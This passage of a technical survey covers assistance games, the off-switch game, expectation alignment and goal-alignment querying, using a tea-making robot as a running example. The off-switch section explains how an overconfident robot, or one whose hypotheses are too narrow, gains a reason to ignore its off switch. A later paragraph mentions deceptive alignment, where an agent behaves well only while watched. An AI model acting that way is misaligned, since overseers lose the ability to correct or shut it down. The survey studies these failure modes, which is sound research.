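- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ is the set of goals the person might have
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players receive when the person's goal is θ
- P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal
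- γ is the discount factor.

Only the person knows the goal, θ. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version, the person moves first at each step. The robot sees the move, updates its probabilities for the possible goals, and responds. The aim is to find a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total discounted reward.

The robot's only reward is the one it shares with the person. Learning θ helps it earn that reward, so it can be worth watching, waiting or asking. A system that learns a reward function first and acts on it afterwards can't put off a decision until it knows more. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues (2020) showing that an assistant that learns while it helps can satisfy people's preferences better than one that uses traditional reward learning.

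### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small assistance game to argue that the same uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In the game, the machine can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off (described in Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*).

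Suppose the tea robot is about to open a sealed tin of expensive leaves. Its owner knows whether they want it opened, but the robot does not. There is a 60% chance that opening the tin would please the owner, which is worth 4, and a 40% chance that the owner is saving it for guests, in which case opening it is worth −5.

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Open the tin at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 |
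| Do nothing | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 |

Letting the owner decide is best because they will stop the robot in exactly the cases where opening the tin would be a mistake. If *u* is the value of the action to the person, then

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of leaving the decision to someone who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the value of the best choice the robot can make alone. The two are equal only when the person's decision could never improve on the robot's.

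The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. At 99% confidence that the owner would be pleased, opening the tin is worth 3.91 and letting the owner decide is worth 3.96, so deferring is not worthwhile if the interruption loses more than 0.05. Human error weakens the case for deferring further. If the owner decides wrongly one time in ten, letting them decide is still much better at 60% confidence (1.96 against 0.4), but worse at 99% (3.56 against 3.91). With these numbers, the robot stops deferring at about 92% confidence. Benavoli and colleagues similarly report the original finding that a machine has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

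One reply is that the robot should stop asking once it knows the answer. If it is justifiably 99% sure, further questions waste the owner's time and occasionally lead to mistakes. The danger is therefore mainly overconfidence. Benavoli and colleagues proved that when people are only boundedly rational, a machine will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want, rather than relying on a single best guess. This condition is necessary but does not guarantee that the machine will defer. Preferences also change, and a robot that allows for this has a continuing reason to check.

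The robot faces a harder problem if it has never considered what its owner actually wants. Suppose it allows for only two possibilities, that opening the tin is worth 4 or that it is worth 1, and considers them equally likely. In fact it is worth −5, so the owner presses the off switch. At β = 1, an owner who valued opening the tin at 1 would press the switch by mistake 27% of the time, and one who valued it at 4 would do so 2% of the time. The robot therefore concludes that the value is probably 1, and its estimate falls from 2.5 to about 1.2. More presses push the estimate closer to 1 but never below it, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. The robot treats every press as a mistake, so it would have a reason to ignore the switch if it could.

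A wider set of hypotheses helps. If the robot had started with a 1% probability that opening the tin was worth −5, its estimate would be about 0.8 after one press and about −0.3 after two, provided it treats the presses as independent. But somebody has to think of including the right hypothesis, or one close to it.

The robot could also detect when none of its hypotheses fits. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw actions that were very unlikely under every goal it knows of. It would then detect the poor fit when an owner keeps pressing the switch, but not when a wrong hypothesis happens to predict the owner's behaviour well.

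Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the instruction to shut down strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The robot would then obey the switch even if it was certain that the owner was wrong. The drawback is that it would also obey mistaken shutdowns, and Benavoli and colleagues note that such a priority would be hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

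Benavoli and colleagues also point out that ordinary preference data can make people look less rational than they are. Companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers, with no option to say that the answers can't be compared. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently each time. A machine would interpret this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to that person. The researchers therefore argue that the machine's model should allow for incomplete preferences.

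### Solving the game

Finding the best pair of policies is hard even for small games, because the robot has to plan for everything it might later learn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe two algorithms as performing well in experiments. One is Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero (2025), though it comes without a proof that it plays optimally.

Two papers from July 2026 prove results for different kinds of game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. The person has a preference that the assistant can't see and that can change from round to round. In each round, the person acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. The number of possible pairs of policies grows very quickly, and with ten preferences and ten actions for each player there are already 10²⁰.

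Treating the assistant's policy as a set of offers of the form "if you do this, I will do that" makes the problem manageable. The person picks the offer that best suits their current preference. An extra offer is worth less when the assistant already has many good ones. Problems with this property, called submodularity, have fast approximate methods that reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

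Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance by

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

Over T rounds, their algorithms keep total regret to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret per round shrinks as 1/T^(1/4). Leaving out constants, the average is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code, so that the person can tell the assistant which policy to adopt through a sequence of actions, total regret falls to the order of √T and the average reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

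They also proved that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 1 − 1/e with regret that grows more slowly than T. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP are not equal. The limit applies to the hardest games, and many practical ones may be easier.

These guarantees require the person to follow a particular learning algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round. A tea robot, for example, would need to know how much its owner enjoyed each cup.

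Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in some games the robot can identify the goal from a single action. In their example, a person and a robot build a structure of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each add one more. The goal is either an L shape, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a squatter shape, which needs both at the side.

Suppose the person wants the squat shape, to which the robot gives a probability of 25%, and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone will reason that this is the only correct move for the squat shape and one of two equally good moves for the L. Its probability for the squat shape rises to

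2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

This is still below half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes an L. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side and also made an L, so the person cannot get the shape they want. Assuming people are more reliable does not help, because 0.4 is the limit even for a perfectly reliable person.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that the person chooses actions that make their goal clear. Someone who wanted an L would put their block on top, since no one who wanted the squat shape would do that. The robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means the squat shape. In the limit of perfect rationality, it becomes certain of the goal at once, however unlikely that goal seemed before. They call this way of choosing actions pedagogic, and the robot's way of interpreting them pragmatic.

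They proved that this gives the best possible pair of policies whenever every goal has its own distinct signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. Checking these conditions and computing the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. Many games will not meet both conditions, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave those with ambiguous signals to future work. They tested the method on the same two-shape game.

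Other researchers worry that a pragmatic robot will do badly with people who are not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control. The example suggests that the worry is justified. Suppose 25% of people want the squat shape, and everyone builds as if alone. The first robot always makes an L, so it is right 75% of the time. The pragmatic robot gets every squat shape right, but it also makes the squat shape for the half of people wanting an L who put their first block at the side. It is therefore right only 62.5% of the time, although it is always right with people who do signal.

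### One model of the world

All of these methods assume that the person and the machine agree about how actions work. In goal recognition, the observer uses its own planning model to calculate the person's plan cost for each goal. An assistance game has a single transition function T, and both players know P₀. The inverse-planning models above allow people to be wrong about the state of the world, such as which tin holds the good leaves, but still assume that people know what each action does.

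The owner who says "Make me some tea" while picturing the robot on a ladder violates this assumption. Suppose the robot treats the request as a choice between saying "tea" and "good tea", and in its own model "tea" gets the old leaves. At β = 5, with the same values for the leaves as before, an owner who cared about the leaves and knew that "tea" would get the old ones would almost always ask for good tea, while an owner who didn't care would be equally likely to say either. If the robot initially considered both kinds of owner equally likely, it is now almost 99% sure that this owner doesn't care which leaves it uses.

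It has reached the wrong conclusion, and a higher β or further requests for "tea" would make it more confident. Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what its writer wants, has the same problem if the writer misunderstands the machine.

In principle, the robot could treat what the owner believes about its actions as another unknown, alongside their goal. This is difficult in the case of the two tins because the same request fits both an owner who knows what the robot will do and doesn't mind, and one who wants good tea but has the wrong idea about the robot. To tell them apart, the robot needs other evidence about what the owner wants or what they believe it can do.

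## Why can a carefully chosen objective still produce unwanted behaviour?

An owner who asks for "tea" and gets tea made from the old leaves may have chosen the words carefully. The owner has forgotten the old tin, so "good tea" would sound as odd to them as "tea made with water". Mechergui and Sreedharan use the water example to show why asking people whether they have mentioned everything doesn't help. People leave out the water because they can't imagine making tea without it, and rereading the request won't bring it to mind.

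One explanation is that people choose an objective by predicting what the machine will do with it, and that this prediction depends on their model of the machine. If that model is wrong, they can reason flawlessly, check the objective against everything they know, and still ask for something they don't want.

Researchers broadly agree that misalignment happens because people fail to foresee what their specifications will lead to. Mechergui and Sreedharan object that most research attributes this failure to the difficulty of writing reward functions and overlooks what people believe about the machine. To separate the two causes, they used classical planning, which has no rewards. Their tea-making example still goes wrong, so reward functions can't be the only cause. This doesn't show how often false beliefs cause misalignment in practice, because the experiments used simulated people rather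 than data on the mistakes people make when they set objectives.

Some evidence from people comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about what an agent could do significantly affected the preferences they stated. Simple interventions could change those beliefs. The participants were stating preferences rather than writing an objective, but their answers depended on their beliefs about the agent, as the claim predicts.

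### When is a goal misaligned?

Let Gᴴ be the stated goal, G* the intended goal, and Dᴿ and Iᴿ the actions and starting state in the planner's model. T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) is the state that the planner reaches by carrying out the action sequence π. The stated goal is misaligned if there is some π for which

T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ, but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*

A request is misaligned if some plan meets the stated goal but not the intended one. The plan that uses the old leaves ends in {tea made} but not *good tea*, so the owner's request is misaligned.

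*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) applies the same definition to language models, with the example of a bank's chatbot. A customer asks it to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately with all the money in the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. This meets the stated goal but not the customer's expectations about when to pay and where the money would come from.

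A goal is misaligned if any plan that achieves it is bad, even one the planner would never choose. Suppose the owner swaps the tins, so the good leaves are within easy reach and the old ones are on the top shelf. The shortest plan now makes good tea, but the goal {tea made} is still misaligned because a longer plan with the old leaves also achieves it. This standard is strict, but it would matter if the good leaves ran out, because the planner could then achieve its goal with the old ones.

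The definition does not include the human's model of the planner, so a goal can be misaligned for reasons other than false beliefs. An owner who knows about both tins but forgets to mention quality has also given a misaligned goal. So has an owner whose robot can't reach the good leaves, although in that case no rewording would get them good tea.

### Two switches, the wrong way round

Mechergui and Sreedharan explain their expectation-alignment framework with the pair of switches described earlier, but here both switches work perfectly. The left switch leads to the safe state and the right switch to the unsafe one, where the robot can do nothing more. The supervisor mistakenly believes that the left switch leads to the unsafe state and the right switch to the safe one.

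An expectation set represents what the supervisor wants. Here it contains ⟨{safe}, >, 0⟩ and ⟨{unsafe}, =, 0⟩, which mean that the robot should spend some time in the safe state and none in the unsafe one. Whether a policy satisfies these expectations depends on whose model of the switches we use to calculate its state occupancies. Pressing the right-hand switch satisfies both expectations in the supervisor's model and neither in the planner's.

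The supervisor could hand over the set itself, which would be easy with three states, but in a larger problem a reward function may be much more compact, perhaps a few lines of code. People may also ignore states that they believe are impossible. Someone who thinks a robot can't jump onto the table is unlikely to list "on the table" among the states to avoid.

To choose a reward function instead, the supervisor has to guess how the robot will respond to it. Mechergui and Sreedharan represent this guess with a planning function, which takes a model and a reward function and returns the policies that the supervisor thinks the robot might choose. A reward function is human-sufficient if every one of those policies satisfies every expectation in the supervisor's model. Suppose the supervisor offers a reward of 1 for pressing the right-hand switch and 0 for the left-hand one. They predict that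 the robot will press the right-hand switch and end up safe, so this reward function is human-sufficient.

A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if, in the planner's model, at least one optimal policy for it breaks an expectation. In this example, the only optimal policy is to press right, which takes the robot to the unsafe state and breaks both expectations. This test considers only optimal policies, so it is more lenient than the test for goals, where any valid plan can reveal a fault.

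An expectation-aligned policy satisfies every expectation in the planner's model. In the example, that policy is to press left, which earns no reward. The definition doesn't require a high reward, so a planner that has worked out what the supervisor expects can disregard the reward values the supervisor specified.

Even a supervisor who knows exactly what each switch does could mispredict the robot's behaviour by being wrong about how it chooses. For example, they might assume that it will press the nearer switch. They could also misjudge the occupancies. People handle probabilities badly, and a supervisor who knows that a switch fails one time in five might treat it as reliable and overlook the path to the unsafe state.

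### Is there a "true" reward function?

Much research assumes that the reward function a person writes is a proxy for a true one. For example, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), reward hacking occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some action in some state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan reject this assumption on the basis of a theorem that, for some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. In these cases, no reward function gives the person what they want in both models.

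The proof uses the switches. The robot presses once and can do nothing afterwards, so a reward function is just two numbers, *l* for pressing left and *r* for pressing right. The supervisor will accept it only if *r* is at least as large as *l*, since otherwise they would expect the robot to press left and end up unsafe. But then pressing right is optimal, and in the planner's model that leads to the unsafe state. A reward function with *l* larger than *r* would get the robot to safety, but the supervisor would reject it.

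Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward function. They also say the theorem rules out inverse reward design, because that method looks for a single reward function that applies in both the intended and the actual environment.

The proof works only because the robot is rewarded for pressing a switch. Suppose instead that the robot stays in its end state and, as in the earlier example, receives 1 per step when safe and −1 when unsafe, with the same discounting. In the supervisor's model, pressing right is worth 9 and pressing left is worth −9. In the planner's model, these values are reversed. The supervisor expects the robot to press right, but it presses left and ends up safe, as the supervisor wanted.

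| Reward function | What the supervisor expects | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing right | Presses right, ends up safe | Presses right, ends up unsafe |
| 1 for pressing left | Presses left, ends up unsafe | Presses left, ends up safe |
| 1 per step when safe, −1 when unsafe | Presses right, ends up safe | Presses left, ends up safe |

Mechergui and Sreedharan define rewards for every combination of state and action, so their formal definitions allow this reward function. They mention only in a footnote that a modeller could limit which actions are possible in a state. End states without actions also cause a problem for the expectations, because a state's occupancy is the sum of the occupancies of the actions taken there. A safe state with no actions would have an occupancy of zero, so no policy could count as visiting it. Adding a "wait" action solves this, but then the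 supervisor can reward waiting in the safe state, and the example no longer proves the theorem.

The theorem is still true. It holds trivially if both switches lead to the unsafe state in the planner's model, because then no policy is acceptable whatever the reward. It can also hold when each model has an acceptable policy. Suppose the switches control a patrol robot, and its owner wants it to check the kitchen on some nights and the garage on others. The owner believes that the left switch sends it to one of the two rooms at random and the right switch always sends it to the kitchen. In fact the right switch picks a room at random, and the left switch always sends the robot to the garage. Let *l* and *r* be the rewards for pressing each switch, and *k* and *g* the discounted rewards for a night in the kitchen or the garage. The owner will expect the robot to press left only if

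l + (k + g)/2 ≥ r + k, which means l − r ≥ (k − g)/2

The robot will be sure to press right only if

r + (k + g)/2 > l + g, which means l − r < (k − g)/2

No choice of the four numbers satisfies both conditions, even though the owner can reward states as well as actions.

The supervisor has simpler expectations, wanting the robot to reach one state and avoid another. For expectations like these, a shared reward function exists whenever both models contain an acceptable policy. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in the wanted state and a large penalty for each step in an unwanted one. A finite problem has a finite number of policies, so some penalty is large enough to outweigh anything the robot could earn from a policy that risks an unwanted state. Using the larger of the penalties needed for the two models makes the best policy acceptable in both. Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments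 used expectations of this kind, with rewards attached only to states. The problem in the theorem could therefore arise in those experiments only if one model made the expectations impossible to meet.

### What a reward function carries with it

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour had already studied what happens when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual view that reward functions transfer better than policies, because even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a reward function can fail to transfer too. It may have the form

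r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where *r* is the true reward, Φ assigns a number to each state, and T(s, a) is the state that action *a* leads to. The extra terms leave the best policy unchanged as long as T is correct. If the actions lead somewhere else, the reward function can favour the wrong ones.

A reward for pressing right has a similar flaw. The supervisor values the safe state but rewards pressing the switch they believe leads there, so the reward depends on their mistaken belief. Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, a reward function can match the true one under every possible set of action effects only if it depends only on the state. In their simulations, rewards learned with this restriction still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour after the environment changed, while methods that ignored the problem failed.

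Rewarding states does not always work, however. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar theorem with an example that reverses the one with the switches. The supervisor cares about states but rewards an action, whereas in this example the task concerns actions and the reward can depend only on states. There are two rooms and two actions. In one environment, the first action keeps the agent in its room and the second moves it to the other room. In the other environment, the effects are swapped. The task is to take the first action in room 1 and the second in room 2. An agent that does this settles in room 1 in the first environment and in room 2 in the second, so no single reward for being in a room works in both. A reward for taking the right action in each room would.

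A reward function that works in both models sometimes exists, but the supervisor has no reason to prefer it because every human-sufficient reward function looks right to them. Mechergui and Sreedharan also cite research showing that people write their own solution strategies into reward functions, as the supervisor does by rewarding the right switch.

A planner can't easily recover the shared reward function either. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, point out that two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in the kitchen where someone demonstrated baking a cake, but different behaviour in another kitchen. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people choose, their behaviour leaves the reward function too ambiguous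 to guarantee the right policy once the effects of actions change.

The theorem therefore leaves open that a true reward function exists in some cases, and that inverse reward design can work in some cases. The result depends on which model the planner uses for the inference. As with the request for tea, a planner that interprets the reward for pressing right in its own model will draw the wrong conclusion. If it uses the supervisor's model, it can infer that the supervisor wants the safe state, and press left. Expectations have the advantage of applying directly in either model, even in cases like the patrol robot, where no single reward function is enough.

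### Other things that can go wrong

A robot can end up in the unsafe state for reasons that have nothing to do with the supervisor's beliefs about the switches.

| What goes wrong | An example with the switches | Would it help to tell the supervisor how the switches work? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the machine | The supervisor has the switches the wrong way round | Yes |
| Badly designed reward | A bonus for speed outweighs the penalty for being unsafe | No |
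| Unmentioned side effect | The left switch also turns off the freezer | Only if they didn't know about the freezer |
| Coding error | The supervisor types a minus sign by mistake | No |
| A trained system pursues something else | The robot has learned to press whichever switch is lit | No |
| Error in the planner's model | The robot has the switches the wrong way round | No |

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses the story of King Midas to illustrate badly specified rewards. Midas asks a genie to turn everything he touches into gold, and loses his food, his water and his daughter. Van Roy argues that Midas specified his preferences inaccurately. He failed to think through the consequences of his request, though he wasn't missing any fact about the genie, which did exactly what he asked.

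Mechergui and Sreedharan would count this as faulty reasoning, which they list alongside false beliefs as a cause of misalignment. Including faulty reasoning lets their account cover Midas but makes it less distinctive, because if every failure of foresight counts, the account adds little to what researchers already agreed on. The more specific prediction is that people would choose different objectives if someone corrected their beliefs about the machine. That is true of the tea drinker, who would ask for good tea on hearing about the old tin, but not of Midas.

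Even a person who foresees everything can't write a suitable reward function for some tasks if rewards depend only on the current situation and not on the history. Abel and colleagues proved that no such function exists for these tasks, even in a known environment. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. No reward function of this kind makes the four policies that do this better than all the others. In expectation-alignment terms, a person with a task like this would have no human-sufficient reward function to choose, so the definition of misspecification, which covers only human-sufficient reward functions, wouldn't apply.

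Coding errors can fall outside the definition for the same reason. If a stray minus sign turns the supervisor's reward for pressing right into a penalty, the resulting reward is no longer human-sufficient, so the definition doesn't count it as misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that they leave such errors aside, and note that people often misspecify rewards even without them.

Side effects fit the framework better. The supervisor can require an occupancy of zero for any state in which the freezer is off. Under the framework, people fail to mention such states because they believe the robot will never reach them. But people also forget about things they know, and a model of their beliefs won't reveal those omissions.

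The framework also assumes that the machine optimises the objective it receives. This is fair for a classical planner, which searches for plans that achieve the stated goal, but a trained system may have learned to pursue something else. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes deceptive alignment, in which an agent acquires misaligned goals during training and behaves well only while people are watching. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes robots that generate a sensible plan and then act against it. The definition of misspecification covers only optimal policies, so a reward function could count as correctly specified even though the system behaves badly.

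The planner's own model can be wrong too. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses AI systems that act rationally on a mistaken model of their environment. Their actions determine what data they see, so mistaken behaviour can persist. The expectation-alignment definitions treat the planner's model as correct. If the supervisor is right about the switches and the planner has them reversed, the reward for pressing right still counts as misspecified and pressing left still counts as expectation-aligned. But pressing left now takes the robot to the unsafe state, while pressing right to maximise the reward would have kept it safe.

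Mechergui and Sreedharan treat at least some of these gaps as separate problems. They describe whether a user's wishes fit society's values as a question orthogonal to theirs, and add that work on it would still benefit from their methods. Sikes and Sreedharan also describe goals that a system can't achieve as orthogonal. A defender could say the same about trained systems, since even a machine that reliably pursues its objective needs the right objective.

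That is a reasonable division of labour, but it is hard to reconcile with Mechergui and Sreedharan's strongest claim, that people's inability to model the machine is "at the heart of all value alignment problems". Their arguments give much better support to a weaker claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that the mismatch between expected and actual behaviour is one of the main factors behind misalignment.

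## How can a planner recover a goal from a plan it cannot carry out?

A robot that has a model of its owner's mistake can learn from that mistake. Suppose the owner who asks for tea also describes the plan they had pictured, including the ladder. The robot can't carry out this plan, but the plan still shows how the owner thought things would turn out. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the task of using this evidence human-aware goal alignment. They argue that existing methods for eliciting people's preferences don't fit this task, because none lets a machine learn from information a person gave while holding false beliefs about the machine.

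The robot starts with seven things:

- its own actions, Dᴿ, and starting state, Iᴿ
- the stated goal, Gᴴ
- the actions, Dᴴ, and starting state, Iᴴ, in the human's model of the robot
- the person's plan, πᴴ
- a way to ask whether any given fluent belongs to the intended goal, G*.

The robot has to find a plan that achieves G* in its own model, if one exists, and ask as few questions as possible. The person can also describe how they would make the tea themselves, in which case the robot simulates that plan in a model of what the person can do.

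### What the plan gives away

Mechergui and Sreedharan's assumptions place the intended goal between the stated goal and the state that the person expects, Sᴴ, which the robot finds by simulating their plan in the human's model:

Gᴴ ⊆ G* ⊆ Sᴴ

In the small version of the tea example, any combination of the six unstated fluents might matter to the owner, so there are 64 possible goals. Only two of these fluents, *ladder climbed* and *good tea*, are true in the expected state, so the owner's plan reduces the 64 possible goals to four.

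The upper limit is useful even when the robot can't tell which of the remaining goals is right. If the robot can reach a state that contains all of Sᴴ, it will satisfy all of them and doesn't need to ask. This works only because the robot has a model of what the owner believes. If it simulated the owner's plan in its own model, the simulation would stop at the ladder.

The method relies on people being able to recognise a good outcome and think of a way to reach it, even when they can't list everything that makes it good. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that methods for learning from human demonstrations generally rely on this too.

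### How to ask

When the robot can't reach the whole expected state, it has to find out which parts matter. It could ask, "Are you sure you only need me to make tea?" In their conference paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan say that questions like this are "bound to fail". In a thesis from later in 2024, Mechergui says only that they are unlikely to succeed. The reason in both cases, as the water example illustrates, is that the owner would have to notice an omission that their own beliefs hide.

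The alternative is to name a fluent and ask about its absence: "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" The owner then only has to judge the possibility instead of having to think of it. Mechergui and Sreedharan expect people to be able to answer such questions because people find it natural to think about goals, and they cite psychological research suggesting that people plan in terms of goals and subgoals. The argument is plausible, but their tests used only simulated answers, which are always correct.

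Real people's answers could mislead the planner when the fluent is a means to something else. Suppose the robot asks, "Would you mind if I didn't climb the ladder?" An owner who thinks the ladder is the only way to reach the good leaves may take this as an offer of worse tea and say that they would mind. The robot would then conclude that the owner insists on the ladder and report that no suitable plan exists, although it could have made the tea they wanted without climbing it.

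A better question would be, "Would you mind if I got the good leaves without climbing the ladder?" But the robot can ask this only if it already suspects that the goal is to get those leaves. It could ask about the leaves first, but that would take an extra question.

### Which question comes first

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm works as follows:

1. Look for a plan that achieves the stated goal in the robot's own model. If there is none, report this and stop.
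2. Simulate the person's plan, and look for a plan that achieves the whole expected state. If there is one, carry it out without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, list the unstated fluents in the expected state, with the most valuable question first.
4. Ask about the next fluent on the list. If the person wants it, add it to the goal, and stop if the robot can't achieve the enlarged goal. If the person doesn't want it, drop it and look for a plan that achieves everything left, including the fluents the robot hasn't asked about. If there is one, carry it out.
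5. If the list runs out, plan for the goal that the answers describe.

The robot often finishes without identifying the person's exact goal, because it can stop as soon as it has one plan that covers every goal still possible.

To order the questions, the robot first estimates how likely the person is to want each fluent *f*. It uses a formula adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's goal recognition:

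p(f) ∝ exp(−β · |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|)

C(πᴴ) is the number of actions in the person's plan. C(π_f) is the number in the shortest plan that achieves both the stated goal and *f* in the human's model. If the person's plan is longer than the stated goal requires, an unstated wish may explain the extra actions. A fluent that accounts for all of them gets the highest score.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose this time the owner knows about the old tin but forgot to say which leaves they wanted. In the owner's model, making tea from the old leaves takes three actions: take the leaves, boil the water, and brew. The owner's plan takes five, because the robot also has to bring the ladder and climb it. The expected state has two more fluents than before, *ladder at cupboard* and *made with water*.

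| Unstated fluent | Shortest plan for tea and this fluent | Difference from the owner's plan | Score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tea | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder climbed | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder at cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Made with water | 3 | 2 | 0.14 |

The good leaves and the ladder tie for first place, as they do in Mechergui and Sreedharan's account of the example. Water comes last, although the owner wants it. Even the shortest plan uses water, so a wish for water doesn't explain why the owner's plan is longer. The low score does no harm, because the robot drops a fluent only when the owner says it doesn't matter.

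Next, the robot works out the value of asking about each fluent:

V(f) = p(f) · V(f wanted) + (1 − p(f)) · V(f not wanted)

Ideally, the two values on the right would be the probability that the answer settles what to do. That happens if the robot learns that the intended goal is out of reach, or if one plan now covers every goal that is still possible. Computing this exactly would mean testing every possible goal, and with 55 unstated fluents there are about 36 quadrillion. Mechergui and Sreedharan use an approximation based on the blocking fluents, the ones in the expected state that the robot can't achieve together:

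- V(f wanted) is 1 if the robot can't achieve *f* at all. Otherwise it is the product of the probabilities of all the blocking fluents.
- V(f not wanted) is the product of the probabilities of the blocking fluents other than *f*.

They prove that the approximation never overstates the true value, provided that the fluents' probabilities are independent.

Suppose the robot can carry a ladder but not climb one, so *ladder climbed* is the only blocking fluent. The formula for p(f) gives only relative scores, so suppose also that multiplying them by 0.8 gives the probabilities. Asking about the ladder then has a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, since a product of no probabilities counts as 1. Either answer shows whether the robot can achieve the goal, because the goal is impossible if the owner wants the ladder climbed and nothing else blocks it if they don't. Asking about the leaves has a value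 of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and so do the other two questions.

The robot therefore asks about the ladder. If the owner doesn't mind, it looks for a plan that achieves everything else on the list and finds this one: bring the ladder, extend the arm, take the good leaves, boil the water, brew. The owner gets good tea after one question, but the robot has carried a ladder to the cupboard for no reason, because it never found out whether the owner wanted it there. The algorithm minimises questions and ignores the effort of satisfying wishes the person may not have.

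The probabilities have a weakness too. The formula scores each fluent separately, and the algorithm orders the questions only once, so the robot doesn't use the answer to one question to reconsider the other fluents. For example, if the owner has said that they want good tea, this explains all five actions, so there is little reason to think that they also care about the ladder.

The scores don't help when the owner has forgotten the old tin. In that owner's model, the ladder plan is the shortest way to make any tea, and it also achieves every fluent in the expected state. No fluent needs a longer plan, so every difference is 0 and every score is 1. The same happens whenever the person's plan is the shortest one for the stated goal in their own model. This case best fits Mechergui and Sreedharan's explanation of misalignment, in which the stated goal looks complete to the person who chose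 it. The robot can still identify the fluents it can't achieve and ask about those first.

### How hard is the problem?

Mechergui and Sreedharan proved that goal alignment is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time.

The proof builds on Bylander (1994), who proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that this holds even if no action has more than two preconditions.

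Mechergui and Sreedharan show how to turn any planning problem into a goal alignment problem. The robot's model is the original planning model, and the person's intended goal is the original goal. The person's model contains a magic action that has no preconditions and achieves the whole goal at once, and the person's plan consists of that single action. The robot can learn the exact goal because it may ask about every fluent, but it must still find a plan that achieves it in its own model. It succeeds only if the original planning problem has a solution, so any method that solves every goal alignment problem would also solve every planning problem.

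Mechergui and Sreedharan take this as a sign that alignment remains hard even without reward functions or chance, but the difficulty in the proof comes entirely from planning. A robot that knew the goal from the start would face the same problem, so the result doesn't show that hidden wishes make planning harder. PSPACE-hardness also describes the worst cases, and planners solve many practical problems quickly.

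The algorithm is also provably complete, meaning that it finds a suitable plan whenever one exists, provided its questions are answered correctly. In the worst case it asks about every unstated fluent in the expected state, which identifies the goal exactly. With 55 such fluents it would ask at most 55 questions, far fewer than the 36 quadrillion possible goals but still far too many for a task as simple as making a cup of tea.

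### Twenty-five planning problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on problems from international planning competitions, five from each of five domains. The robot had the original model. They made the human's model by deleting random preconditions and delete effects, and the stated goal by removing one random fluent from the original goal. A program answered the queries. They ran each problem ten times and compared the number of queries with the number needed to ask about every unstated fluent in the expected state.

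| Domain | Problems that needed no queries | Average queries in the others, out of those possible |
|---|---|---|
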